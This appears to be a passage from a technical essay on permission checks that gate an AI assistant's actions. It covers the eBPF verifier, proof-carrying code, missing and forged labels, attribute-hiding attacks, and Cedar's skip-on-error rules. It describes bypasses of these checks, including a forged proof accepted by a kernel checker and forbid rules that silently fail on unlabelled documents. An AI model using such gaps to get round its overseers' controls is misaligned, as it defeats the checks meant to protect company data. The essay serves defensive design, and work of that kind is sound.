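To measure what a simple list gives up, Pérez-Acle used machines small enough to classify exactly. The study covered every possible machine of this kind with three to five internal states, from 2,744 machines with three states to more than five million with five.

| Rule | The list admits a machine only if | Permitted machines admitted, three states | Permitted machines admitted, five states |
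|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform the forbidden operation | the operation appears nowhere in it | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Confidentiality: output must not depend on the secret | it contains no instruction to publish | 35.3% | 10.9% |

Neither list admitted a forbidden machine, but as the machines got larger, the false-denial rate rose from 28.1% to 52.7% for safety and from 64.7% to 89.1% for confidentiality. Every safe machine that the safety list refused contains the forbidden operation in a state it never reaches, and a larger machine has more places for such an operation.

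These losses come from the crudeness of the lists, not from the halting problem, because every machine in the study could be classified exactly. The percentages give equal weight to every possible machine, so they can't be used to predict how many useful scripts a company would lose.

### Why randomising the gatekeeper does not help

A gatekeeper that must have no chance of admitting a forbidden program cannot approve more programs by flipping coins, although random choices sometimes help where a fixed procedure struggles. Whenever a coin-flipping gatekeeper approves a program, it does so after a finite number of flips. A gatekeeper without coins could therefore try every finite sequence of heads and tails and approve a program if any sequence leads to approval. It would eventually approve every program that the random gatekeeper had any chance of approving, and it would never approve a forbidden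 program, because no sequence of flips leads to its approval.

Allowing a randomized gatekeeper some errors doesn't help either, if it must be right with a probability of at least two-thirds on every program. A computer could simulate the gatekeeper on longer and longer sequences of coin flips, add up the probability of each answer, and return the first answer whose total passes one-half. That answer would always be correct, so the policy would be decidable after all.

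The result doesn't rule out a classifier that is right about 99% of the scripts a company normally sees. But that accuracy is an average over those scripts, so it doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right about any particular script, especially one written to defeat it.

### The Linux kernel's verifier

A mistake in an eBPF program, the modern form of BPF, could compromise a whole Linux machine, so a verifier examines each program before it loads. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the verifier rejects programs that have unbounded loops or exceed 4,096 instructions for unprivileged users or a million for privileged ones. It then simulates the program and tracks what each processor register might contain.

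Because eBPF programs have to finish, exact checking would be possible in principle, but the verifier uses approximations to keep the analysis manageable and so refuses some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first record takes up u bytes, and the program limits the second to the remaining 800 − u, so the total can't exceed 800. But the verifier tracks only the range of each number separately. It calculates that u and 800 − u can each be anywhere from 0 to 800, adds the two ranges to get a possible total of 1,600, and rejects the program.

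*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of 235 verifier rejections, reproduced from developers' reports, code fixes and the kernel's own tests. In 191 cases the program had a bug. In the other 44 (about 19%) the source code was correct, and the cause was the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). This 19% is not a false-denial rate, because the study did not count the correct programs that loaded. Nearly half of the rejections returned the same generic error code, which makes it hard for a developer to tell a false denial from a real bug.

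A more precise verifier would refuse fewer safe programs, but it would need more code, all of it in the trusted base. *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su) reports that the current verifier's complexity and frequent updates keep introducing soundness bugs, any of which could let an unsafe program through.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

Proof-carrying code shifts most of this work from the gatekeeper to whoever submits the program. The submitter supplies a proof that the program is safe, and the gatekeeper only checks it. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one only requires going through its steps in order. The searcher can be unreliable or even hostile because a sound checker rejects invalid proofs, just as a sound verifier keeps a bad classifier from corrupting an allowlist.

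Sun (2025) proposed a system of this kind for Linux in the patch series *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the verifier can't establish that an operation is safe, it sends the exact condition that must hold to software outside the kernel, which looks for a proof. For the 800-byte example, the proof has 33 steps and relies on the fact that u + (800 − u) = 800. Sun reports that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed with this system. The proof-search software can exceed 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only a checker of about 5,000 lines.

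Even that little code contained serious mistakes. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker. It accepted some steps without checking them, and one of its multiplication rules was true of ordinary integers but false of the fixed-size numbers that computers use. In signed eight-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. The researchers used this false rule to build a 13-step "proof" that the checker accepted for any claim. An attacker could have used it to get an unsafe program past a safety check, which would be a false permission.

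Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. It rejected the forged certificates and accepted every valid one the old checker had accepted, plus 16 more. It also limits the time and memory for each certificate and rejects any that exceed those limits, so running out of resources can cause only a false denial. The trusted base still includes the part of the kernel that determines what must be proved, the formal model of computer arithmetic and the C compiler.

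These proofs are certificates, so for unrestricted programs the general limit still applies.

### When the limit does not apply

The halting problem matters only when the gatekeeper must predict the behaviour of programs that can perform any computation and run for any length of time. The company's original rule covers only a fixed list of verbs, such as "read" and "send", and a finite set of files, so software can check every combination. False denials can still come from wrong labels or an incomplete list, but no theorem makes them unavoidable. Designers similarly restrict policy languages so that software can analyse the rules.

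A syntactic rule, which concerns the text of a program, is also easy to check, because software can establish with certainty whether a script contains a send command. But if the company cares about what the script does, a rule against send commands will refuse safe scripts whose send command never runs, as in the small machines.

Limiting how long a program may run also makes an exact answer possible. If the system stops every script after T steps, the gatekeeper can run the script for T steps in a sealed environment and see whether it breaks the rule. The test must cover every input the script might receive, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bits.

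No shortcut works for every program, even for a single input. Pérez-Acle adapts Turing's argument to a script that runs the gatekeeper on the script's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. A gatekeeper that answers well before the time limit of T steps will be wrong about this script, so one that is always right must sometimes do roughly as much work as running the script to the limit. In a simulation of eight gatekeepers, only the one that ran the script for all T steps correctly judged the script built to contradict it. The seven faster ones failed at every time limit tested.

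The system can also count steps during the real run. The eBPF Foundation describes a tool that adds a counter to eBPF programs and stops them at a set limit. In tests, some real programs that the verifier had rejected ran safely with this tool.

The company can avoid prediction by letting the script run and checking each email as the script tries to send it. The checkpoint in front of the mail server already works this way. Hamlen and colleagues explain that such a monitor can enforce a "never" rule that no advance check can enforce exactly, because the monitor only has to recognise a forbidden action that is about to happen. But it may stop a script that has already updated half the sales records, and someone then has to undo the changes.

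## Missing labels and wrong labels in permission rules

The checkpoint in front of the mail server checks every email the assistant tries to send, but it relies on labels to identify public attachments. Labels can be wrong or missing. If the company's classifier runs every night, a document written in the morning has no label until that night. A scanned or encrypted file may never get one. The wording of the company's rule determines whether the assistant can send an unlabeled document.

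One possible wording is "refuse if confidential", which lets the assistant send any document in the store unless its label is "confidential". Another is "allow only if public", which lets it send a document only if the label is "public". When every document has a correct label, the two rules give the same answers. They can differ when something is wrong with the label on the draft price list, which is confidential:

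| Rule | The price list has no label | The price list has the label "public" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if confidential | Allows it (false permission) | Allows it (false permission) |
| Allow only if public | Refuses it (correct) | Allows it (false permission) |

A default-deny system, which refuses every request that no rule allows, can still use the first rule, "refuse if confidential". That rule is an exception to some broader permission, such as "the assistant may send documents from the store", which covers the price list. If the label is missing, the exception doesn't apply, so the assistant may still send the price list.

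A missing label has the opposite consequences for a public document. If the press release has no label, "allow only if public" refuses it, which is a false denial, while "refuse if confidential" correctly allows it. Both rules refuse it if its label is "confidential".

Suppose again that the company holds 9,000 confidential documents and 1,000 public ones, and the assistant tries to send each of them once. The classifier has not yet labelled 200 of the confidential documents and 20 of the public ones. It has wrongly labelled 88 of the other confidential documents "public" and 49 of the other public ones "confidential". "Refuse if confidential" then produces 288 false permissions and 49 false denials, while "allow only if public" produces 88 false permissions and 69 false denials. Switching to the second rule prevents 200 false permissions and adds 20 false denials, but it still lets the assistant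 send the 88 confidential documents labelled "public".

An unfamiliar label has the same effect as a missing one. If the finance team starts marking its files "restricted", the first rule lets the assistant send them, because it tests only for the word "confidential".

### Who may change a label

The company can protect itself further by controlling how labels change. Suppose it ranks them from least to most restrictive as public, internal and confidential. "Allow only if public" causes no false permissions as long as every document's label is at least as restrictive as the document requires, because anything labelled "public" is then really public. Three rules keep this condition true:

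- A document without a label counts as confidential, so the condition holds from the start.
- The classifier may raise a restriction by itself. A stricter label can't break the condition, even if the classifier is wrong.
- Lowering a restriction requires a verified addition, meaning evidence, separate from the classifier's opinion, that the document belongs at the lower level.

A file is treated as confidential if either the employee or the classifier labels it confidential, so the classifier can override an employee's "public" label but not a "confidential" one.

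A lowered label, like an allowlist entry, applies only to the contents that the verifier examined, so an edit must return the document to the strictest level until a person or program verifies it again. When the assistant combines several documents in one email, the email needs the strictest of their labels. Information-flow types apply the same rule to data inside a program.

A match with a file on the company's website, or a sign-off from someone who has read the document, can justify lowering a label just as it can justify a new allowlist entry. A second source whose errors are independent of the classifier's can also help, but it isn't a sound verifier, because it makes false permissions rarer without ruling them out. Suppose two classifiers each label 1% of the company's 9,000 confidential documents "public". If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.01% of the documents,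 or roughly one. If they make their mistakes on the same documents, as two models trained on the same examples might, both will be wrong about 90.

These rules also make false denials accumulate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the public documents each night, independently of the night before, about 45% of them would be labeled confidential after a month. A classifier that always gave the same answer for an unchanged file would mislabel fewer documents, but each retraining could still add new mistakes while the old ones remained. The company needs a routine way to lower labels, or staff will press for a broader permission rule.

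The State Department's cable model does not follow the third rule, since people check only a sample of its declassifications. Those checks can show how often the model is wrong, but they cannot stop mistakes outside the sample. Requiring a signature for every cable would stop more mistakes, but it would also bring back much of the reviewing that the model was meant to save.

Before relying on an automatic labelling product, a company should find out whether the classifier can lower an existing label and how the checkpoint treats unlabelled files. The company can't learn either from the classifier's accuracy.

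### Hiding part of a request

The company controls the labels on its documents, but the person making a request may supply other information in it and may gain by leaving some out. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, call such an omission an attribute-hiding attack and believe they were the first to identify it. In their example, company A lets its employees open its confidential files unless they also work for B, a direct competitor. The policy refuses a request that lists both employers, but allows it if the person leaves out B.

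Rewording the policy cannot fix this, because the shortened request is identical to one from an honest employee who works only for A. A policy based only on the shortened request must either allow both people or refuse both.

In later work, Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems*, define the property that such a policy lacks. They rank requests by how much information they contain and decisions by how much they benefit the requester. A policy φ is monotone if, for all requests q and q′,

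q ≤ q′ implies φ(q) ≤ φ(q′).

When a rule can only allow or refuse requests, it is monotone if removing information from a request never turns a refusal into a permission. "Allow only if public" is monotone because deleting a label can only cause a refusal, but "refuse if confidential" is not, because deleting the label "confidential" turns a refusal into a permission.

A monotone policy can't treat an extra fact as a reason to refuse, so company A has to require evidence that the person has no other employer. It could ask for a statement from a trusted register, which nobody would gain anything by hiding. The email checkpoint can use the same approach. If it passes every request that is inside the ceiling and has no flag, it can't distinguish a document whose flag was lost from one the classifier found harmless. It can instead require a mark confirming that the classifier examined this document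 and did not flag it, so that losing the mark causes a refusal.

### Match, no match and absent

PTaCL is a small policy language that Crampton and Morisset designed with this attack in mind. Each rule has a target, a condition that determines which requests the rule covers. In many languages, a request either matches a target or doesn't, but PTaCL has a third value for requests that don't mention the attribute the target tests. The target "employer is B" has the value *match* if the request lists B, *no match* if it lists only other employers, and *absent* if it lists no employer.

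If the target matches, the system applies the rule. If it does not match, the rule is "not applicable", which is different from a refusal. If the attribute is missing, the rule may or may not apply, so the system returns the set of decisions that covers both possibilities. It allows the request only if "allow" is the only decision in the set.

Company A's policy on B shows what this achieves. Suppose one rule permits everyone, a second refuses anyone who works for B, and refusals override permissions.

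| Employers listed | Target "employer is B" | Possible decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | match | refuse | refused |
| A only | no match | allow | allowed |
| none | absent | allow, refuse | refused |

The third value catches a person who hides every employer but not one who hides only employer B, because the request still lists another employer and nothing seems to be missing.

### When hiding cannot help

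Crampton and Morisset prove two results about when hiding attributes gives an attacker no advantage. The first assumes that the source of the attributes returns either all the values of an attribute, such as a person's employers, or none of them. It also assumes that the policy's targets don't use an operator that turns *absent* into *no match*. Under these assumptions, removing information from a request can only add to the set of possible decisions, so if "allow" is the only possible decision for the shortened request, it is also the only one for the full request.

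The second result, Theorem 7, makes no assumption about the source but requires every target in the policy to be weakly monotonic. This means that removing information never moves a target higher on the scale, which runs from *absent* through *no match* to *match*. "Employer is B" satisfies this condition, but "Employer is not B" fails it because hiding B changes the target from *no match* to *match*.

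The theorem also limits how rules may combine. Its two parts cover policies built with different operators:

1. If the policy uses only "and" and "not" (which swaps allow and refuse), and the shortened request has a single possible decision that is either allow or refuse, the full request has the same decision.
2. If the policy uses only "and" and "deny by default" (which turns "not applicable" into a refusal), and the shortened request can only be allowed, the full request can only be allowed.

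Either part protects against hiding if the system allows a request only when "allow" is the sole possible decision. Using "not" and "deny by default" together can undo this protection, because "deny by default" turns a rule that doesn't apply into a refusal, and "not" turns that refusal into a permission.

The "and" in the theorem also differs from the usual way of combining rules. If one part of the policy allows a request and the other is not applicable, the result is "not applicable", so the request fails. With this operator, company A's general permission and its rule about B would never let anyone in, because the B rule always either refuses the request or doesn't apply. The company would have to rewrite its policy as a list of things a request must contain.

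### XACML

XACML, a standard language for access rules, has a "deny overrides" operator that ignores rules that are not applicable, as in the table above. Crampton and Morisset need all three of their operators to express "deny overrides", so Theorem 7 doesn't cover policies that use it. Those policies need the all-or-nothing assumption instead.

*Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) compared policy languages partly by how their policies behave when information is added to a request. According to Crampton and Morisset's 2012 paper, it showed that XACML 2.0 lacks monotonicity, which it called "safety". A language fails this test if even one policy written in it fails, so some XACML policies may not be open to attack, but the language doesn't prevent a careless author from writing one that is.

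Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, built a tool that checks whether someone can defeat a given PTaCL policy by hiding information. In their example, an organisation forbids anyone to review a document submitted by someone of the same nationality. For a document from an Austrian, one policy refuses Austrians and allows everyone else. A person with French and Austrian citizenship can defeat it by hiding the Austrian one. A second policy allows French citizens and refuses everyone else, so hiding a nationality can't help. But this policy is still incorrect, because it lets the same person review the document without hiding anything, which the organisation's rule forbids.

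The tool doesn't have to test every possible combination of nationalities. All countries that the policy doesn't name have the same effect, so one stand-in can represent them, and it is enough to remove one item at a time. Of 300 randomly generated policies, 252 were resistant, though random policies say little about the ones organisations actually use. The search time also grows exponentially with the number of attribute values a policy names. (Cedar, a newer policy language, can check rules in advance for attributes that may be absent.)

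Refusing every request with a missing attribute would cause needless false denials, partly because it is hard to say what is missing. A contributor to OASIS's *New Issue#66*, a discussion on the XACML standards committee's mailing list, gave the example of a resource with two rules. One admits web users with an authenticated cookie, and the other admits computers on the internal network. A computer on the internal network may have no cookie and doesn't need one. PTaCL's sets of decisions can handle this case if either rule is enough to grant access, because the decision is to allow with or without the cookie.

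XACML 2.0 also lets the system report that it could not decide because an attribute was missing. This would help the company tell a missing label from a deliberate refusal, so it could fix a false denial by labelling the file instead of loosening the rule. In another OASIS discussion, a contributor did not know whether any implementation used this feature.

### From a probability to a set of decisions

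Crampton, Morisset and Zannone (2015) argue in *On missing attributes in access control* that the set of decisions PTaCL or XACML returns does not always match the outcomes that are possible. For example, the set for the request that lists only employer A contains only "allow", even though the person may also work for B, in which case the policy should refuse.

They propose treating the retrieval of attributes as an uncertain process. The system considers every full request that could have produced the one it received and finds the decision for each. For the person who lists only A, it would consider both "A" and "A and B", get "allow" and "refuse", and so refuse. This stops the attack but also shuts out the honest employee unless the system has a reason to rule out B. Checking every possibility can also take a long time, because 20 facts that may or may not be missing give more than a million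 combinations.

Crampton, Morisset and Zannone extended the method to probabilities, using PRISM, a program that analyses models with random steps. The same idea can be applied to a classifier that gives probabilities for labels. The draft price list scored 0.84 for being public, and the system could use the score as follows:

1. List every label that has some probability. Here these are "public" at 0.84 and "confidential" at 0.16.
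2. Apply the rule to each label. "Allow only if public" allows the request under the first label and refuses it under the second.
3. Collect the decisions and allow the request only if they all agree on "allow". Here they disagree, so the system refuses.

The figure of 0.84 doesn't affect the outcome, because any chance that the document is confidential is enough for a refusal. The method can still allow a request when both labels lead to "allow". For example, if the company added a rule letting the assistant send any document to its outside auditor, the assistant could send the auditor the price list despite its uncertain label.

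When the label does matter, the strict method is of little use with most classifiers, because they rarely give any label a probability of exactly zero. Even the press release, at 0.98, has a 2% chance of being confidential, so the system would refuse it. The company could ignore labels with a probability below 5%. The press release would then pass, while the product manual, at 0.91, would not. But this cut-off would bring back false permissions, because some documents with a 2% chance of being confidential will be confidential. If the classifier is overconfident, more than 2% of them will be.

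*Handling Incomplete Information in Policy Evaluation using Attribute Similarity* describes another approach, which makes a probabilistic decision based on the available attributes and their similarity to the missing ones. This could reduce false denials. But if the system guesses a missing label and then treats the guess as fact, the label may be wrong, and monotonicity does not protect against wrong labels.

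### Labels that are present and false

Monotonicity compares a request with shorter versions of itself. If someone changes the price list's label from "confidential" to "public", the new request contains a false item but is no shorter than the old one, so the definition does not limit how the policy responds. The rule "allow only if public" is monotone but still releases all 88 confidential documents that the classifier labelled "public".

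Under a monotone policy, an attacker has a reason to forge labels, because adding the right one can turn a refusal into a permission. Anything that can apply the label "public" is therefore part of the trusted base. This includes the classifier if it can apply the label without a check, however carefully the company has worded its rule.

Attributes can be false even when no attacker is involved. *On Attribute Retrieval in ABAC* (Morisset, Ravidas and Zannone, 2020) points out that systems often retrieve attributes from outside sources such as sensors and access points, and that incorrect values can lead to incorrect decisions.

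A digital signature on each label would let the checkpoint confirm where the label came from and that nobody had altered it since. This would stop an employee from relabelling the price list by hand. But if the classifier itself had labelled the list "public", the signature would be valid and the assistant could still send the list.

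## Checking policies before they run

Before the assistant sends anything, the company can use software to check whether a rule lets unlabelled documents through. The software can't determine from the rule's wording whether the price list's label is true. The rules must be in a language simple enough for software to analyse. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, designed an open-source language called Cedar with such analysis in mind.

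### Cedar's decision rule

Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. (Cedar's own term for a single rule is "policy", a word that usually means the whole set.) The company could write one broad permission and one exception:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"assistant", action == Action::"send", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource.label == "confidential" };
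```

The first rule lets the assistant send any document. The second stops anyone from sending a document labelled "confidential".

For each request, Cedar evaluates every rule to true, false or an error. It allows the request if at least one permit rule is true and no forbid rule is true, and otherwise refuses it. Cedar therefore refuses any request that no rule addresses. The order of the rules makes no difference.

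AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* describes how Cedar's developers proved some of this mathematically. They wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. One theorem is that the model refuses a request if any forbid rule is true for it, whatever the other rules are. The longest proof is about the validator, a tool that looks for mistakes in rules before anyone uses them. That proof is 4,686 lines long and took 18 person-days.

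The proofs apply to the model, which has 1,673 lines. Applications run a separate version written in Rust, which has about 25,000 lines including tests. The developers compare the two every night on millions of random inputs, which provides strong evidence that they agree but not a proof. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*, a 2023 talk about an earlier model, reports that this approach had exposed dozens of bugs in the model and the implementation.

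### A forbid rule that drops out

If the draft price list has no label, Cedar can't compare its label with "confidential", so the forbid rule produces an error. Cedar then ignores that rule, and the permit rule lets the assistant send the price list. The theorem covers only forbid rules that evaluate to true, so this mistaken permission doesn't contradict it.

Cedar's designers chose to skip rules that fail, which they call "skip on error". According to Cedar's documentation, they considered refusing a request whenever any rule failed, but an application with 100 working rules might then start refusing everything after someone added a faulty 101st. Skipping the faulty rule avoids such an outage. This is safe for permit rules, since it can only cause a false denial, but skipping a forbid rule can allow a request that should be refused.

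One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example. A policy lets users connect to any endpoint but forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless a field called `viaAdminNetwork` is true. When a connection comes from outside that network, the surrounding software omits the field instead of setting it to false. The forbid rule then fails on the connections it should stop, so Cedar allows them.

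An application can be stricter than Cedar. Cedar returns a list of the rules that failed along with each decision, so the company's checkpoint could turn "allow" into "refuse" whenever the list contains a forbid rule. Failed permit rules would not cause extra denials. The company would have to build this itself, because Cedar 4.11.0 still only skips failed rules. Cerbos, a competing permission engine, has added a strict mode that turns errors in a rule's conditions into denials.

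### A repair that passes validation and still fails

The validator checks the rules against a schema, which describes the application's data. The schema lists the kinds of people and objects, their attributes, the type of each attribute and whether it is optional. The validator can therefore catch a rule that misspells `resource.label` as `resource.lable`. A forbid rule with this typo would fail on every request and never forbid anything.

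If the schema makes the label optional, the validator also rejects the company's forbid rule, because the rule reads an attribute that may be absent. Cedar's documentation recommends checking first that the attribute exists, using the word `has`. The obvious repair is therefore:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource has label && resource.label == "confidential" };
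```

The validator accepts this rule, but the assistant can still send unlabelled documents. When the label is missing, `resource has label` is false, so the forbid rule doesn't apply and the broad permission does. The repair also makes the fault harder to notice, because Cedar no longer reports an error. A checkpoint that refuses requests after errors would have stopped the unlabelled price list under the original rule, but it will let the list through under the repaired one.

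| Label on the document | Original forbid rule | Forbid rule with `has` | Permit only if "public" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "public" | allow | allow | allow |
| "confidential" | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| "restricted" | allow | allow | refuse |
| none | allow, with an error | allow, with no error | refuse |

The validator guarantees that the rules it accepts will not produce most kinds of error on data that fits the schema. It cannot check whether those rules treat an unlabeled document the way the company intends.

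### Two repairs that work

One solution is to replace the broad permission with a rule that requires the right label:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"assistant", action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource has label && resource.label == "public" };
```

A missing label now leads to a refusal, as it does under any monotone policy. But someone may later add a second, broader permit rule, which would be enough on its own to let a document out. The company can guard against this by also forbidding every send `unless { resource has label && resource.label == "public" }`. One Cloud Please repairs the endpoint policy in the same way. A missing label would disable a prohibition written with `when`, but with `unless` it disables only the exception, so the send is still forbidden. The drawback is that if the company later decides that its outside auditor may receive confidential files, a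 new permit rule won't be enough, and someone will have to amend the prohibition.

The other solution is to make the label a required attribute in the schema and check both the rules and the data against that schema. The data check is necessary because Cedar, by default, relies on the application to supply data that fits the schema. If an unchecked document lacks its required label, the forbid rule still fails and Cedar skips it. Cedar has tools for checking requests and data, but the application must refuse any request that doesn't pass.

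Even then, the documentation lists some errors that validation doesn't prevent. One arises when the application gives Cedar no record of the document, perhaps because someone has just created it. A forbid rule that tries to read the document's label will fail, and the broad permission will let the document out. A forbid rule that passed validation may also begin to fail if a developer later makes the label optional again, so the company has to validate its old rules again after every schema change.

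A required label can also be any text, so it might be "restricted", which a rule against "confidential" doesn't cover. In newer versions of Cedar, a schema can list all the permitted values of certain types, and the validator rejects a rule that refers to a value outside the list.

### Asking a solver

A company could test its policy on a hundred labeled documents and still miss a fault that affects only unlabeled ones. Symbolic analysis covers every possible document at once by turning the policy into a formula and using a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

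Suppose the company wants to know whether the assistant can ever send an unlabelled document. For the broad permission and the forbid rule with `has`, the analysis works as follows:

1. Represent the document by an unknown label ℓ, which is either absent or some text.
2. Translate the rules. For a send by the assistant, the permit rule is always true. The forbid rule is true when ℓ is present and ℓ = "confidential".
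3. Combine them according to Cedar's decision rule. The assistant can send the document when it is not the case that ℓ is present and ℓ = "confidential".
4. Add the fault to the formula, by asking for an ℓ that satisfies step 3 and is also absent.
5. The solver answers that "absent" itself satisfies both conditions. The tool turns this into a concrete counterexample, a request by the assistant to send a document that has no label.

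If the company permits only documents labelled "public", step 3 requires ℓ to be present and step 4 requires it to be absent. The solver finds that no such label exists, which proves that the policy never lets the assistant send an unlabelled document, including any written in the future.

The result depends on the question the company asks. The version with a required label also passes this test, since the schema rules out documents without one. But if the company asks whether the assistant can send any document whose label isn't "public", the solver can return one labelled "restricted".

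This kind of analysis can also confirm the argument about ceilings. Suppose the checkpoint passes the classifier's verdict to Cedar as an attribute, and forbid rules deny any request the classifier flags. The company can check whether the ceiling alone would allow every request the full policy allows. The solver treats the verdict as unknown, so a proof covers every verdict the classifier could give.

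*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the translation into formulas as "sound, complete, and decidable". Questions about Cedar's rules are decidable, unlike questions about what programs do in general, because the language omits features such as loops and the ability to change data while evaluating a rule.

### Verifying the analysis itself

The translation into formulas could itself contain mistakes. For example, if it treated a forbid rule that fails as a refusal, the solver would certify policies that let documents out. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a framework that translates the rules and turns the solver's answers back into example requests. It uses proofs in Lean to guard against mistakes in both steps.

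Torlak used it to verify five analyses from a service at AWS. They check whether a policy:

- denies every request;
- allows every request;
- allows everything that another policy allows;
- allows exactly the same requests as another policy;
- has no allowed request in common with another policy.

The company can express its question using the last of these. Somebody writes a second policy that permits only sending unlabelled documents, and the analysis looks for a request that both policies allow.

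Each analysis is sound, meaning that when it reports that a property holds, no request violates that property. Each is also complete, so every counterexample it reports is real. An older AWS tool for a different policy language is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms. Verifying the five analyses took one working day, but only because Torlak had already spent about 500 hours proving the framework correct.

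A demonstration tool built on the analyses ran about 1,500 queries on eight example applications. The median query for each application took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve on an ordinary four-core processor. The tool found likely mistakes in three of the applications, where some rules had no effect because other rules already covered the same requests. Cedar's developers had published all eight applications as examples, so the result doesn't show how often companies' own policies contain mistakes. A redundant rule also doesn't by itself allow a request that should be denied.

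The proofs assume that the solver is correct. They also assume that the data contains a record for everything the rules and the request mention, so the analysis would not warn the company about the document created a minute ago. AWS's production service is a Rust translation of the verified code, and daily random tests compare the two.

Developers can also use the analysis to check policy changes. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application in which people may view their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits this rule into separate ones for readability and adds a rule that forbids access to private photos. The comparison shows that the new version, which looks equivalent, is less permissive because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

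### Deny rules that refuse too much

The photo developer wrote a prohibition that was broader than the policy. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured how often this happens when someone writes deny rules from a plain-language description of a policy. Their shield enforces these rules as its forbidden list after the classifier has run. They call a deny rule sound if it never refuses a request that the policy grants.

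The study used all five policies in ABAC Lab, a public research collection in which each policy has both a prose description and formal rules. One researcher and three language models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) turned the prohibitions they found in the prose into deny rules. The models received only the prose and a list of the available attributes. Software then checked every deny rule against every possible request, of which the largest policy had 794,250.

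The researchers separated two kinds of mistake. A writer may read too much into a sentence, such as taking "The author of an item can read it" to mean that nobody else can. A writer may also faithfully transcribe a sentence that does state a restriction and still produce an unsound rule. Only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions, one for a document service and one for workforce management. On these, 16 of the researcher's 23 faithful rules were unsound (70%). The researcher had seen the audit results. The models, which had not, had rates of 50%, 58% and 66%.

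Unsound deny rules usually came from the word "only". One sentence in the document policy says that only the sales department may read invoices, but a later rule lets auditors read them too, so a deny rule based on the first sentence wrongly blocks the auditors. In 97% of the cases where an unsound rule refused a permitted request, the permission came from a different rule than the one the writer had transcribed. The company could make the same mistake if the marketing chapter of its handbook says that only marketing staff may send brochures, while another chapter lets the assistant send anything public.

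If the shield had enforced these rules unchecked, it would have refused between 16% and 78% of the requests that the policies grant, depending on the writer and the policy. These are shares of possible requests, not of the requests people actually make. Nobody would have received an error message, and the refusals would have looked like those of a cautious classifier.

Checking the rules takes about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop. Testing a random sample of requests is a poor substitute, because if a rule wrongly refuses 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of including none of them.

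A deny rule can also match no requests, which was true of 12 of the models' 113 rules. Several of these came from a sentence about registered private receivers of documents, although all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. Such a rule is trivially sound because it refuses nothing, but a company might think it offers protection. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore recommend reporting how many requests each rule covers.

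A lemma in the same paper confirms that the shield gives no protection on requests that the list doesn't name. Better protection requires a longer list, but the unsound rules came from writing that list. After the researchers removed those rules, the remaining ones refused nothing that the policies grant. However, they covered at most 3% of the requests that the document policy refuses, and 15% to 50% of those that the workforce policy refuses. The classifier would still have to decide at least 97% of the possible requests that the document service should refuse.

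Two policies are too few to show how common the problem is. The audit also assumes the formal rules are correct. If the prose described what the organisation actually wanted and the formal rules were too permissive, some of the "unsound" deny rules would have been correctly blocking actions that the formal rules wrongly allowed.

### Policies that a language model drafts

Language models now write permission rules in commercial products. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents, has a policy feature that became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no rule permits. An administrator can describe the permissions in plain English, and a language model converts the description into Cedar rules.

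AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how the service checks draft policies. The service first builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and validates the draft against it, which catches references to tools or parameters that don't exist. It then uses symbolic analysis to look for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions. One example permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, so it permits none. Another permits bulk discounts when the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, so it permits all of them. The findings guide corrections to the draft.

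When the administrator attaches rules to a gateway, the service analyses the whole set. For instance, it can find that a rule permitting refunds below $100 for Gold customers has no effect because another rule forbids their refunds below $500. AWS claims that the drafting loop "significantly improves the accuracy" of the rules but gives no figure.

These checks look for general signs of a mistake and don't compare the draft with what the administrator meant. If the administrator asks for refunds below $500 and the model writes $5,000, the draft passes because it still allows some requests and refuses others. The forbid rule with `has` would pass for the same reason. An unconditional permission to send documents might trigger a warning because it allows every send, but a permission limited to one large folder might not. To catch the fault, somebody has to specify separately that unlabelled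 documents must never leave, and have the solver test the draft against that requirement.

The administrator can also turn off most of the checks. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes a strict mode, which rejects a rule if the analysis finds anything, and a mode that runs only the schema checks.

Since June 2026, AgentCore's rules have also been able to use results from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content filters, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a forbid rule that applies a threshold to a violent-content filter's score, which runs from 0 to 1. Used this way, the filter can only remove permission, as in design B. A company that relies on such a rule should test what happens when the filter returns no score, because Cedar ordinarily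 skips a forbid rule if evaluating it causes an error.

### Following data through a script

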